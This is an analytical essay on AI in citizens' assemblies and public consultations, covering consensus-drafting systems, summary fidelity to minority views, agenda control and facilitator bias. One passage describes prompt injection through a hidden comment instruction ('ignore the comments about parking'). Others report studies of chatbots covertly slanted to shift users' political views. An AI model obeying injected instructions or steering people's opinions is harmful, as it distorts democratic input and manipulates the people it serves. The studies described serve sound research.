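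Most of the newer work tries to change how the system reaches a statement. The Habermas Machine writes complete drafts and then runs a simulated vote on them. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule while the statement is being written. At each step, their method considers several possible next words and estimates how well each resulting partial statement fits every participant's opinion. It then ranks the partial statements by how well each fits the participant it suits least, and keeps the top four.

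They tested it on three cases from the Habermas Machine's data, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model prompted with a person's opinion gives the statement a high probability. For the least satisfied participant, their best method scored 2.9 on average, compared with 9.7 for a version of the Habermas Machine running on the same model and 15.7 for the original.

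The comparison favours the new method, because it searches for statements with low perplexity and the others do not. Blair and Larson point out that the original's score is also worse because a different model wrote its statements. In a separate check, the model's scores matched 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion only loosely. The new method may well serve dissenters better, but these numbers mainly show that it finds statements with low perplexity.

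A more radical successor removes people from most of the process. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and stores what it learns. The agent can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for its user, propose group statements and rank everyone else's. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings and pick a winning statement, and the result changes whenever someone joins or edits a contribution. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

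The agents' opinions were more alike than those of users whom the agent had interviewed about the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Users can correct what their agent has written, but only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever changed one. In the Habermas Machine, minorities got their extra weight from participants' criticism, so a system whose users can object but almost never do loses most of that protection.

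Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write the statements. Two other models judged the statements in ten discussions. The table shows three of the methods. "Representative" is how often the judge found that a statement fitted a user better than a plain summary did, and "specific" is a score from 1 to 5 for how close the statement came to a usable policy.

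| Method | Representative (GPT judge) | Representative (Claude judge) | Specific (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to one model | 50% | 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Request to "be specific" | 26% | 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents propose and vote (Schulze) | 62% | 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between a statement that people recognise as their own and one that a government could act on. The French votes on palliative-care spending fit this conclusion, since the version without a figure won far more support. But whether their own evidence supports it depends on which AI judge is used. The GPT judge rated the statement far less representative when the prompt asked for specifics. The Claude judge rated that statement almost as representative as the one from the agents' vote, and much more so than the one from the plain request. Because the two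 models disagree so much about what users would think, the next step should be to ask users directly.

Simulated participants have the same weakness. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of a well-known logic puzzle with AI agents, giving each agent one person's initial answer. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had. In comparisons designed to count consensus the same way for people and agents, the gap was about 34 percentage points for agents in an ordinary chat mode and 44 for agents that reasoned before answering. The agent groups that agreed were not reliably right.

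Part of the original gap arose because about a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. But a gap remained when Shao compared only cases with similar participation. Its size may be different for political questions, such as what the voting age should be, because they don't have a correct answer as a logic puzzle does. Still, a developer who tests a consensus system on simulated citizens should expect it to look more successful than it would with real ones.

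## How faithfully AI summarizes many contributions

The minister who ordered a consultation and nearly all of those who took part read only a summary of the replies, so leaving a view out of the summary has almost the same effect as deleting it. Members of an assembly can object, as some did in Finland when ChatGPT made their questions too general, but someone who sent one of 50,000 replies to a government department will probably never find out that their view was left out.

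The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government's own team for building AI tools. Most evidence on AI summaries comes from surveys and consultations like these, where people reply individually without deliberating. An assembly with hundreds of tables would face much the same summarizing task.

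### Counting votes or condensing text

Polis, an online platform, counts votes and so avoids the problem of interpreting text. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who voted alike and highlights the statements that divide the groups and those that unite them.

Suppose 100 people vote and the software finds one group of 70 and another of 30. Everyone in the larger group agrees with statement A, and nobody in the smaller group does. Statement B has the support of 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, which is 60% of each. A leads by 70 votes to 60 in an ordinary tally, but only B has a majority in both groups.

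Anyone who has the voting data can repeat this calculation, but Polis barely uses what people wrote. Tessler and colleagues point out that voting on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views. The 60 people who support B, for example, may do so for incompatible reasons.

Some tools have a language model write a prose summary straight from the contributions. Others have the model list themes and tag each contribution with the ones it mentions, so that officials can count how often each theme comes up. Unlike a prose summary, tagging leaves a record for each contribution that a person can spot-check.

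### Whose views a summary covers

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a large test of prose summaries. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans for their opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects from tipping to tariffs. Five language models summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented them, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

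To compare more models without recruiting thousands more people, the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict such ratings. It scored 18 models' summaries of between 10 and 300 opinions. On its scale of 0 to 1, a rating of 1 corresponds to 0.25 and a rating of 5 to 0.75, so each rating point equals 0.125. The best model, GPT-5-mini, averaged 0.62, which corresponds to a rating of almost 4. The worst averaged 0.55, or 3.4.

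Summary quality improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers see this as a failure to use larger inputs. They may be right, but after 100 opinions on tipping, the next 200 probably repeat most of what people have already said, so including them would improve a summary little.

More seriously, the summaries represented people with minority views worse than everyone else. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each. They identified minorities by asking people whether their view differed from that of most Americans and, separately, by using software to pick out unusual opinions. The table shows the gap for each kind of minority.

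| Who counted as the minority | Will tariffs help or harm the country? | How has AI changed your life? |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose text the software found unusual | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

When the researchers picked people at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance does not explain the results. The largest gap, 0.08, is about two thirds of a point on the five-point rating scale, and a gap of 0.02 is about a sixth. Across all ten questions, the software's minorities scored 0.036 lower on average. The gap was similar for every model, from 0.031 to 0.040, so an organiser could not have avoided it by choosing a different model. The Habermas Machine represented its minorities better, but it worked with groups of about five people who could criticise the draft.

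### Feeling unusual and being unusual

The two definitions identify different people. To apply the second, the software turned each opinion into an embedding and looked for opinions with few close neighbours. On tariffs, it searched separately among people who expected good effects, bad effects and neither, and selected the most unusual tenth of each group.

The researchers measured the overlap between the two minorities by dividing the number of people in both by the number in at least one. The result was between 0.09 and 0.10 on each question. Two groups that each contained a random tenth of the sample would score about 0.05, so people who felt unusual were not much more likely than others to have written something unusual. One person who claimed a minority view had written that it was too early to tell what tariffs would do, a view many others shared. The software identified someone who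 used AI to help ferment kombucha, but that person did not consider this a minority position.

Neglecting the smaller side of the tariff debate in a national summary would matter much more than leaving out kombucha, which would wrong nobody. Neither definition directly measures whether a summary neglects the smaller side. People can be wrong about what most others think, and the software compared each person only with those on the same side.

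The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because it comes from DeliberationJudge's scores rather than from the people concerned. Those scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. This is much higher than the best general-purpose model's correlation of about 0.20, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation is human inconsistency, which no judge could predict.

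Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of scores, but a consistent bias does not. If the judge tends to give low scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions, whatever the summary says, that alone would produce a gap, because both minorities contain many such opinions. Comparison with random groups cannot rule this out, because those groups contain the usual mix of opinions. Researchers could check by showing the summaries to people in the minority and asking whether their opinions are represented.

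### Newer models and human readers

The 18 models all date from 2025 or earlier. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium. The four models sorted 1,260 public comments on an American proposal about what food shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits.

All four models distinguished supporters from opponents with 93% to 96% accuracy on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. They agreed much less about the comments' main arguments. When asked to name each comment's main argument in a word or two, the models gave three or four different answers for 78% of the comments, even after the researchers had grouped labels with similar meanings. All four agreed on just 1.4%.

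Differences in how models label the same comment could affect policy. A convenience-store worker objected that compulsory stocks of perishable food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini "Inventory waste". An official who read the first label might exempt small shops, while one who read the second might relax the rule on perishables for everybody.

When the models had to choose from 17 expert-written categories, they all agreed on 30% of comments. Their choices matched the human labels from 41% (Mistral) to 70% (Gemini) of the time. But the human labels are not a fixed standard, since one person who labelled 40 of the comments changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine.

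Najera and colleagues measured how models sort comments, not how well summaries cover minorities. Nobody appears to have repeated the DeliberationBank minority test on models from 2026.

DeliberationBank also contains no summaries written by people, so its results cannot show that AI neglects minorities more than a human note-taker would. Older evidence suggests that people neglect them too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, examined summaries of product reviews, tweets, debates and court hearings, and found that both human writers and nine language models of the time often under-represented some groups. Their standard was strict, because a summary failed if any group received less than 80% of its share of the original text. A short paragraph about eight reviews with several star ratings will often fail that test.

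A newer comparison favours AI, but its setting is less like a citizens' assembly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) looked at 12 Swiss proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. AI-written statements generally covered more of the viewpoints within a political party than the party's own press release did. However, the viewpoints came from simulated lawmakers, and parties write press releases to win votes rather than to air internal disagreements. A fair test would have a professional note-taker and a current model summarize the same table discussions, then ask the members which summary represented them better.

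### How British departments checked their tools

Government departments have compared AI with people on the narrower task of tagging responses with themes. When the Department for Work and Pensions consulted the public in 2025 on reforms to disability and health benefits, it tried out Consult, a tool from the Incubator for AI. Consult drafts a list of themes, which officials can edit and approve, and then tags every response.

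In the evaluation, 125 people checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. The Incubator scored agreement with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's tags that the reviewer accepts) and recall (the share of the reviewer's tags that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer tags a response with themes A and C and Consult finds only A, Consult's precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.67. Consult's F1 score averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult's tagging is at least as good as a human process.

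The conclusion does not follow, because both reviewers started with Consult's tags and edited them. Suppose Consult tags a response with A, one reviewer adds B and the other adds C. Each reviewer then has an F1 of 0.67 with Consult but only 0.5 with the other reviewer. This shared starting point tends to make Consult look closer to the reviewers than they are to each other. Reviewers also worked fast, with a median of 19 seconds per response, and may have let doubtful tags stand.

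Reviewers added 19,047 tags to those Consult had assigned and removed 6,498, so they judged that it missed themes about three times as often as it wrongly assigned them. They changed its tags at almost the same rate for disabled respondents (27.0%) as for others (27.6%), which is reassuring in a consultation about disability benefits. The corrections moved the most common themes by an average of only half a place in the ranking. But this comparison excluded themes that came up in fewer than 5% of responses, so on a question with 5,000 responses, a point made by 249 people would not have counted.

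The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) shows how much the checking method matters. The department built the tool with the Alan Turing Institute and tested it in two ways. In the blind test, people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's output, while in live consultations staff corrected that output.

| | Blind test | Staff corrected the tool's work |
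|---|---|---|
| Share of the human list of main themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for tagging responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Part of the difference may be due to anchoring, people's tendency to stick with an answer they have already seen. But the two tests used different questions and the tool improved over time, so anchoring may not explain all of it. The blind figures are the better guide to how the tool performs on its own. On some questions, the department could compare human analysts with one another. The tool generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. This supports using AI for tagging, provided people check the list of themes first.

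The department's tool also looks for rare but important points, which it calls "golden insights". The blind test covered only main themes, so nobody knows how many of these points the tool misses. Staff review its list by reading a random sample of responses, but a sample is a poor way to find something rare. If one respondent in 500 makes a point, the chance that 200 randomly chosen responses include it is:

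1 − (499/500)^200 ≈ 0.33

Two times out of three, the staff would have no way of noticing that the point was missing.

### An outside audit in Canada

In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asked the public what a new national AI strategy should contain. More than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The ministry analysed the responses with commercial survey software and its own system of language models.

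The ministry described its checks only in general terms. *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, quotes the ministry as saying that human reviewers "validated and refined" the analysis, and that the report took some passages directly from the system's output. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that the site later asked how the system had weighted different themes, and that the minister's office referred it to the published summary and data file.

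Publishing the data was more useful than the assurances, because it let outsiders check the summary. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation* compared the official summaries on two topics with the submissions of 2,861 participants, measuring how close in meaning each submission was to a sentence in the summary. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length. That is a low bar, and whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model used.

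Coverage was worst for people who criticised educational technology or distrusted technology and its oversight, which is a problem when a ministry is consulting on how to promote AI. Lack of space doesn't explain this, because Mahajan built summaries of the same length from sentences in the submissions, and they covered other submissions better, including those that had been covered worst. The audit does not show whether the language models or the officials who edited their output left these views out. It also measures coverage roughly, by closeness in meaning, so a sentence that mentions public distrust only to dismiss it would count as covering it.

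### A guarantee for groups that are large enough

An audit can find views missing from a finished summary, but developers can also try to prevent the omissions. A simple method is to have the model count how many people hold each opinion before it writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which this improved coverage of minority opinions, though less reliably in smaller models.

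*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single summary with a short list of statements and offers a mathematical guarantee of proportional representation, using a rule borrowed from elections. If five statements have to represent 100 people, each stands for 20 of them, so any 20 people who could all agree on a statement are entitled to one. Suppose 60 residents want fewer cars in the city centre, 20 want more parking and 20 want better night buses. Five statements about reducing traffic might please the majority, but they would break the rule because the other two groups are each entitled to a statement.

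The basic version of this rule, called justified representation, is weaker than it sounds, because a list satisfies it if even one of the 20 agrees with at least one of the five statements.

To build the list, a language model first looks for the statement that some group of 20 people would agree with most strongly. It predicts how much each person would agree, assigns the statement to the 20 with the highest predicted agreement, and sets them aside. Then it repeats the process with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

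The rule holds because, in any group of 20 people who like the same statement, the first to be set aside receives a statement they like. All 20 were still in the pool when the model chose that person's statement, so it could have chosen the one they share. If it chose another, that statement must have pleased the 20 people it was assigned to, including this person, at least as strongly.

The proof assumes that the model perfectly predicts people's agreement from what they have written and always finds the best statement among all those anyone could write. No current model is guaranteed to do both. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a working version, PROSE, that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its developers found writing the statements much harder than predicting agreement, so they had the system generate many candidates in the hope of including a good one. If the model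 never generates the statement that 20 people share, they lose their place on the list, and readers can't tell from the output that this has happened.

Even a perfect model would not guarantee small groups a place in the summary. Nineteen people who agree with one another would be entitled to one statement in a list of ten, but to none in a list of five. Whoever sets the length of the list therefore also decides how large a minority must be before the summary has to include its view.

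## Who controls the agenda when AI frames the questions and options

Before members vote, somebody chooses the question, the experts, the options and their wording, as well as the length of the list. Political scientists call control over these choices agenda-setting power. Organisers of human-run assemblies already have plenty of it, so a model should be compared with them.

### How organisers framed assemblies in France and Ireland

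France's citizens' convention on climate, which began in October 2019 and voted in June 2020, is unusually well documented because about 30 social scientists attended it. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) is their account. The prime minister set the question, which was how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". He also nominated the two co-chairs of the governance committee. The co-chairs appointed 13 more members, and two further seats rotated among the citizens.

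The committee divided about 150 members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. These topics all concern energy demand, so the convention largely left out energy supply, including nuclear power. The committee also chose the speakers, often without explaining why, and did not act on several members' requests for particular experts. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the members' proposals, technical advisers assessed them and lawyers rewrote them as legal text. The observers saw some advisers push for measures they liked and discard others.

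Organisers shaped the final vote too. They bundled 150 measures into 44 blocks of up to 13 and announced the voting rules a few hours before voting began. Many members objected because they wanted to vote on each measure separately. Members approved 43 of the 44 blocks, 42 of them with at least 85% support. Giraudet and colleagues think that bundling helped to produce this high support, because a member could not reject one measure without rejecting its whole block. Trust in the other groups probably helped as well, since each member had worked on only about a fifth of the measures.

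The researchers conclude that the organisers' influence was significant but left members free to decide. Their best evidence is that prominent organisers more or less openly encouraged members to hold referendums on their measures, yet 60% to 80% of the votes went against doing so for the technical proposals.

Their other main example is less convincing. The committee had planned to discuss the carbon tax, and 72 of 136 members surveyed in the first session supported raising it. During the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a panel of economists on the subject, and the convention never returned to it. Giraudet and colleagues count this as members taking control of the agenda, but a vocal minority also stopped everyone else from discussing an option that a majority of those surveyed had recently favoured.

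The observers also had no second convention for comparison. They could see an adviser pushing a measure, but they could not know what members would have proposed if a sixth group had dealt with energy supply.

In Ireland, too, politicians choose the topic. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) describes chairing the assembly on biodiversity loss, whose 99 members met between May 2022 and January 2023. The government set the subject, and seconded civil servants ran the administration. The Taoiseach (prime minister) nominates the chair. Ni Shuilleabhain considers the assembly free from any department's influence because parliament, which commissioned it, stayed out of its decisions. But the Taoiseach's department handled funding and coordination, so this freedom depended partly on the restraint of officials whose careers lie in government.

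Even abortion, the best-known Irish topic, reached an assembly through a political bargain, not at the request of anyone chosen by lot. According to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, an independent member of parliament demanded that it go on the agenda as a condition for backing a minority government.

Citizens never fully controlled the agenda, so AI would not be taking it away from them. But the French members at least knew who had invited the economists and could interrupt them. It is much harder to challenge an AI system over something it left out.

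### Honest votes on an incomplete list

Leaving out one option can decide a vote even if every member votes honestly and every count is correct. Suppose that an assembly consists of three equal groups, which rank three draft statements like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each statement therefore beats one of the other two and loses to the remaining one, both by two to one. The Schulze method is designed to resolve such cycles, but these three victories are equally large, so it produces a tie.

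Whoever drops one statement from the list breaks the tie. A wins if C is dropped, B wins if A is dropped, and C wins if B is dropped. In each case, two thirds of the members prefer the missing statement to the winner, but they cannot vote for it, and a recount would find no error.

The order of voting matters just as much. If members first choose between A and B, and then between the winner and C, C wins. The statement that enters last always wins, so an organiser who knows the members' preferences can get any result by choosing the order.

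Omissions can matter even if such circles are rare. If one statement would beat all the others but nobody puts it on the list, a less popular one wins. The circle is the extreme case, in which all three statements are equally defensible and whoever trims the list decides which one wins.

A model that drafts the candidate statements is in this position. Statement C can be missing from the Habermas Machine's shortlist because it was not among the model's 64 first-round drafts, or because the system wrongly predicted that people would dislike it. Either can happen without anyone intending it. The developers of PROSE, which builds short lists of representative statements, warn in *Generative Social Choice* that a model may write too many or too few statements from a particular perspective.

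A small bias in drafting can have a large effect. Suppose, as an illustration, that each draft has a 2% chance of taking the position in C, regardless of what the other drafts contain. The chance that none of the 64 does is:

0.98^64 ≈ 0.27

More than a quarter of the time, nobody could vote for C, however popular it was. C is more likely to be left out if the model tends to write near-copies of its earlier drafts. Running the model for longer helps only if it can produce C at all.

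Participants, like the operator, could exploit this. PROSE's developers also warn about prompt injection, in which a participant hides instructions to the model inside an ordinary comment. If the system is badly protected, someone who writes "ignore the comments about parking" in a consultation might remove an option for everybody.

### One model at every table

The drafting problem exists even in a single group. Across groups, the biases of São Tomé's moderators could partly cancel out. Using a single model at every table would prevent this, which can make a large difference.

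Suppose that an assembly has 25 tables, each with its own facilitator, and that each facilitator shifts support for a proposal by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. These figures are hypothetical. If the shifts are independent, the average shift has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points. If one model shifts every table by the same amount, the shifts don't cancel out and the standard deviation stays at 10. Assuming the shifts follow a bell curve, the assembly's result would be off by more than 5 points about 1% of the time with separate facilitators and about 62% of the time with the model.

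Most real cases lie between these extremes. If s is the standard deviation of each facilitator's shift, r the correlation between any two facilitators and n their number, the variance of the average shift is:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding facilitators shrinks only the second term. The table shows the resulting standard deviation, in points, when s is 10.

| Correlation between facilitators | 25 tables | 1,000 tables |
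|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Larger assemblies are more reliable if their facilitators' errors are independent. If those errors have a correlation of 0.3, however, increasing the number of tables from 25 to 1,000 barely improves reliability. This is a problem for the argument that AI improves deliberation by making larger assemblies possible.

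Copies of a model behave similarly, though not identically, in at least one setting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model made forecasting errors with an average correlation of 0.68. By the formula above, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Forecasting errors differ from bias in running a discussion, though, and nobody appears to have measured r for AI facilitators.

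Nobody has measured how much human facilitators shift every table in the same direction either, but the effect is unlikely to be zero. They often have the same training and the same employer. At the French climate convention, a single consortium supplied them, and Giraudet and colleagues noticed that they systematically avoided conflict and preferred consensus to interim votes. Shared habits like these push every table the same way, just as a model would. The briefing papers and the choice of speakers also affect every table, whoever is moderating.

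The size of the bias matters as much as the correlation. If human facilitators' biases have a correlation of 0.3, a single model does better than 25 of them as long as the standard deviation of its bias is below 5.7 points. The human standard deviation of 10 points could easily be too high, since trained facilitators in Tanzania had almost no effect, although Spada and Vreeland found that partisan ones at Yale shifted votes by up to 20 points.

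A more promising reply is that a constant bias is easier to find and fix than 25 different ones. A developer can run the same model on thousands of test discussions, which is impossible with a person. Using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a single direction in a language model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Scores along this direction would correctly rank a pair of tweets, one from each party, about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this component while the model was writing changed its output systematically.

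Tam's result suggests that a lean can be corrected, but an operator could use the same adjustment to add one. Correcting a lean also assumes that it is stable, which is doubtful. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* reports that models answering questions about Brazilian politics shifted towards whatever political identity the user declared. A facilitator that did this might lean left at a left-wing table and right at a right-wing one. These biases would partly cancel out across the assembly, but at each table they would add to the minority's disadvantage.

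*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model's average position can differ from its position on a given subject. A model that is liberal overall may be conservative on climate policy, so a developer who shifts the average to the centre could leave the bias on an assembly's topic unchanged or make it worse. Bias is also easier to correct in numbers than in text. An organiser who knows that a facilitator adds 5 points to support for a proposal could conceivably subtract them, but has no equivalent correction for a drafted paragraph that omits an objection.

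### Whether a slanted model changes people's views

These concerns matter only if a model's bias influences people. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 299 American Republicans and Democrats. Acting as a mayor, each participant divided money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, discussed the choice with a chatbot and then divided the money again. The researchers had secretly instructed some chatbots to be liberal and others conservative.

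Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education funding by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised funding for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education funding by 5.0 points and cut public safety funding by 6.6. The chatbots often persuaded people by reframing the topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025). Participants who noticed the bias seemed no less susceptible to it. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and newer models are unlikely to be less persuasive.

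A model can also influence people without a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics. For some, the page included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies, but those that stressed benefits had no detectable effect on policy support. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to reading an assembly's briefing papers, though assembly members would spend days with the material and could question experts about it.

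AI help with writing may be even riskier, because people take the suggested words for their own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The opinions of those who used the assistant moved towards that side. An assembly that offers members AI help in drafting recommendations would create similar conditions, except that other members also edit the text.

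Warnings produced mixed results. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the writing experiment, told The Star in *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) that they had warned people before or afterwards and "nothing helped". But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when participants were warned that it was biased against their own party. A general notice that models have biases worked less well.

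This distinction makes warnings hard for an assembly to use. Organisers cannot honestly tell both left-wing and right-wing members that the software is biased against them. In this experiment, the warnings also reduced trust in a chatbot that deserved it, because it was arguing for the mainstream view among economists against popular misconceptions.

All the models discussed so far had a slant because somebody gave them one. Organisers are more likely to buy a chatbot and ask it to be neutral. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events changed readers' political opinions even when the requests for them were neutral.

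The most relevant evidence comes from a study of groups, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In five-minute text chats, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, totaling $7,200, among charities. In the main experiment, which had 225 groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitated two rounds and the third had no facilitator. In one of its rounds, Gemini mostly summarized the discussion. In the other, it looked for problems such as a group agreeing before anyone had given reasons.

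Neither facilitator made groups agree significantly more. But people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after discussions with the problem-spotting version, and 3.8 points less after discussions with the summarizing version, than after discussions without a facilitator. Measuring only whether groups agreed would have missed these differences, which were very unlikely to arise by chance, even allowing for the number of charities compared.

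Parisi and colleagues suggest that the software made unusual proposals seem more normal by repeating them. That explains why it would influence a group, but not why it would keep lowering the same charity's allocation, unless the unusual proposals for that charity were mostly low. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they had no human facilitators for comparison, so nobody knows whether a person would have shifted the money less.

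*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports a smaller change. In two studies with 894 people, researchers told an AI facilitator to stay neutral while it ran text discussions of contested proposals. Participants moved towards the proposals by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That figure alone does not show whether the facilitator or the discussion moved them. The shift was the same size in both studies, which suggests a consistent influence rather than noise.

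The experiments leave little doubt that a deliberately slanted model can change political opinions, at least in the short term. The evidence that a supposedly neutral model steers group decisions is weaker. None of these experiments ran over several weekends with briefings, opposing experts and participants who knew one another. Any of these conditions could weaken the effect.

### Who owns and configures the platforms

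At least three parties can affect how such a system behaves. A laboratory trains the language model, a platform's developers write the model's instructions and choose the voting rule, and the organisers supply the question and briefing. Any of them can introduce a bias, and each may know little about what the others have done.

*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that a few private companies, mostly large AI laboratories and civic technology firms, control the infrastructure for AI-enabled deliberation. Public bodies often lack the staff to judge what they are buying, and Weinberg says they routinely waive their right to audit it or use that right badly. A supplier can also change its software or terms without asking them. Unlike election technology, AI in deliberation has no international standard. Weinberg compares this to privatising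 the machinery of elections.

The comparison has some force, but Weinberg does not measure how concentrated the market is or how many contracts waive audits. Assemblies also used private contractors before AI, such as the facilitators at the French climate convention. But with AI, one supplier's update can alter hundreds of assemblies at once, with no visible change in the room.

For *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere contacted 27 online deliberation platforms. Twelve replied, and only six of those used AI. The most common use was automated reporting, on four platforms. Three platforms strongly agreed that AI made deliberation more inclusive and one tended to disagree, but none of them supplied evidence. There were too few replies to show what is typical, though the lack of evidence from the platforms themselves is notable.

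Private companies control only some of these tools. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a university runs the Stanford platform, and Polis is open source, so anyone can inspect its code. British government departments have built their own tools for analysing consultations.

Public ownership, however, is only a partial solution because it replaces a company's interests with a government's. A ministry that summarizes objections to its own policy has a more direct interest in the result than most software firms would. Open code is also only a partial solution, since the organisers may still write the AI's instructions in private. There appears to be no public record of who funds these platforms, although such a record would help outsiders judge whose interests they serve.

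### What members can check

Letting members amend and ratify a text is the most natural safeguard. Members can catch sentences that misrepresent them, and there is good evidence that this process changes the result. Tessler and colleagues report that a round of criticism in the Habermas Machine experiments raised approval and gave minority views more weight. Members are much less likely to notice that an option is missing from the draft, because they have to think of it themselves.

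How well this safeguard works depends on its rules. At the French climate convention, members could propose amendments, but they voted only on those that at least 20 people supported. Ratification is weaker still if an assembly then votes on proposals in blocks. Nobody appears to have tested the most important case, which is whether members ask for a popular option back after it has been deliberately removed.

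Minority reports protect people who lost the argument over wording. If dissenters write their own section, readers can see that an apparent consensus was contested, even if the main text produced by the software doesn't show it. France's convention on the end of life did something similar, but its climate convention emphasized consensus so much that it left "little room for expressing dissent", according to *Deliberating on Climate Action*.

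A minority report works only if the dissenters know which options were left out. In the example with A, B and C, suppose C is left off the list and A wins. Group 2, which ranked A last, might write a report in favour of B, its first choice, with no way of knowing that C would have beaten A by two to one. Organisers also have to decide how many people it takes to demand a report, and should not let the same model write both the main text and the minority report. There seems to be no experiment on whether minority reports correct a biased draft.

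Members could also choose the tool themselves, perhaps after trying several. This would stop organisers from quietly picking a system that suits them and give members a reason to learn how each one works. No real assembly seems to have tried this. At the climate convention, members had two of the 17 seats on the committee that made such decisions.

The charity experiment suggests that trying out AI facilitators would be a poor way for assembly members to choose one. Parisi and colleagues found that participants preferred having an AI facilitator and trusted the process more with one, even though it was changing where their money went. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participants' message counts were about as unequal as before. In a separate comparison of three models, participants liked Gemini and GPT-5 mini better than Claude 4.5 Haiku. The two favourites each wrote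 well over 500 words in a five-minute chat, about five times as much as the three people combined. Assembly members would need evidence about how each system affects decisions, and somebody independent to explain it.

### What outsiders can check

Publishing the instructions and logs would expose the crudest manipulation, such as an order to discourage support for a tax. The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* is more transparent than most. It follows a plain-language rulebook and cites a rule for every decision, so a reader can ask whether the rule was reasonable and whether it applied.

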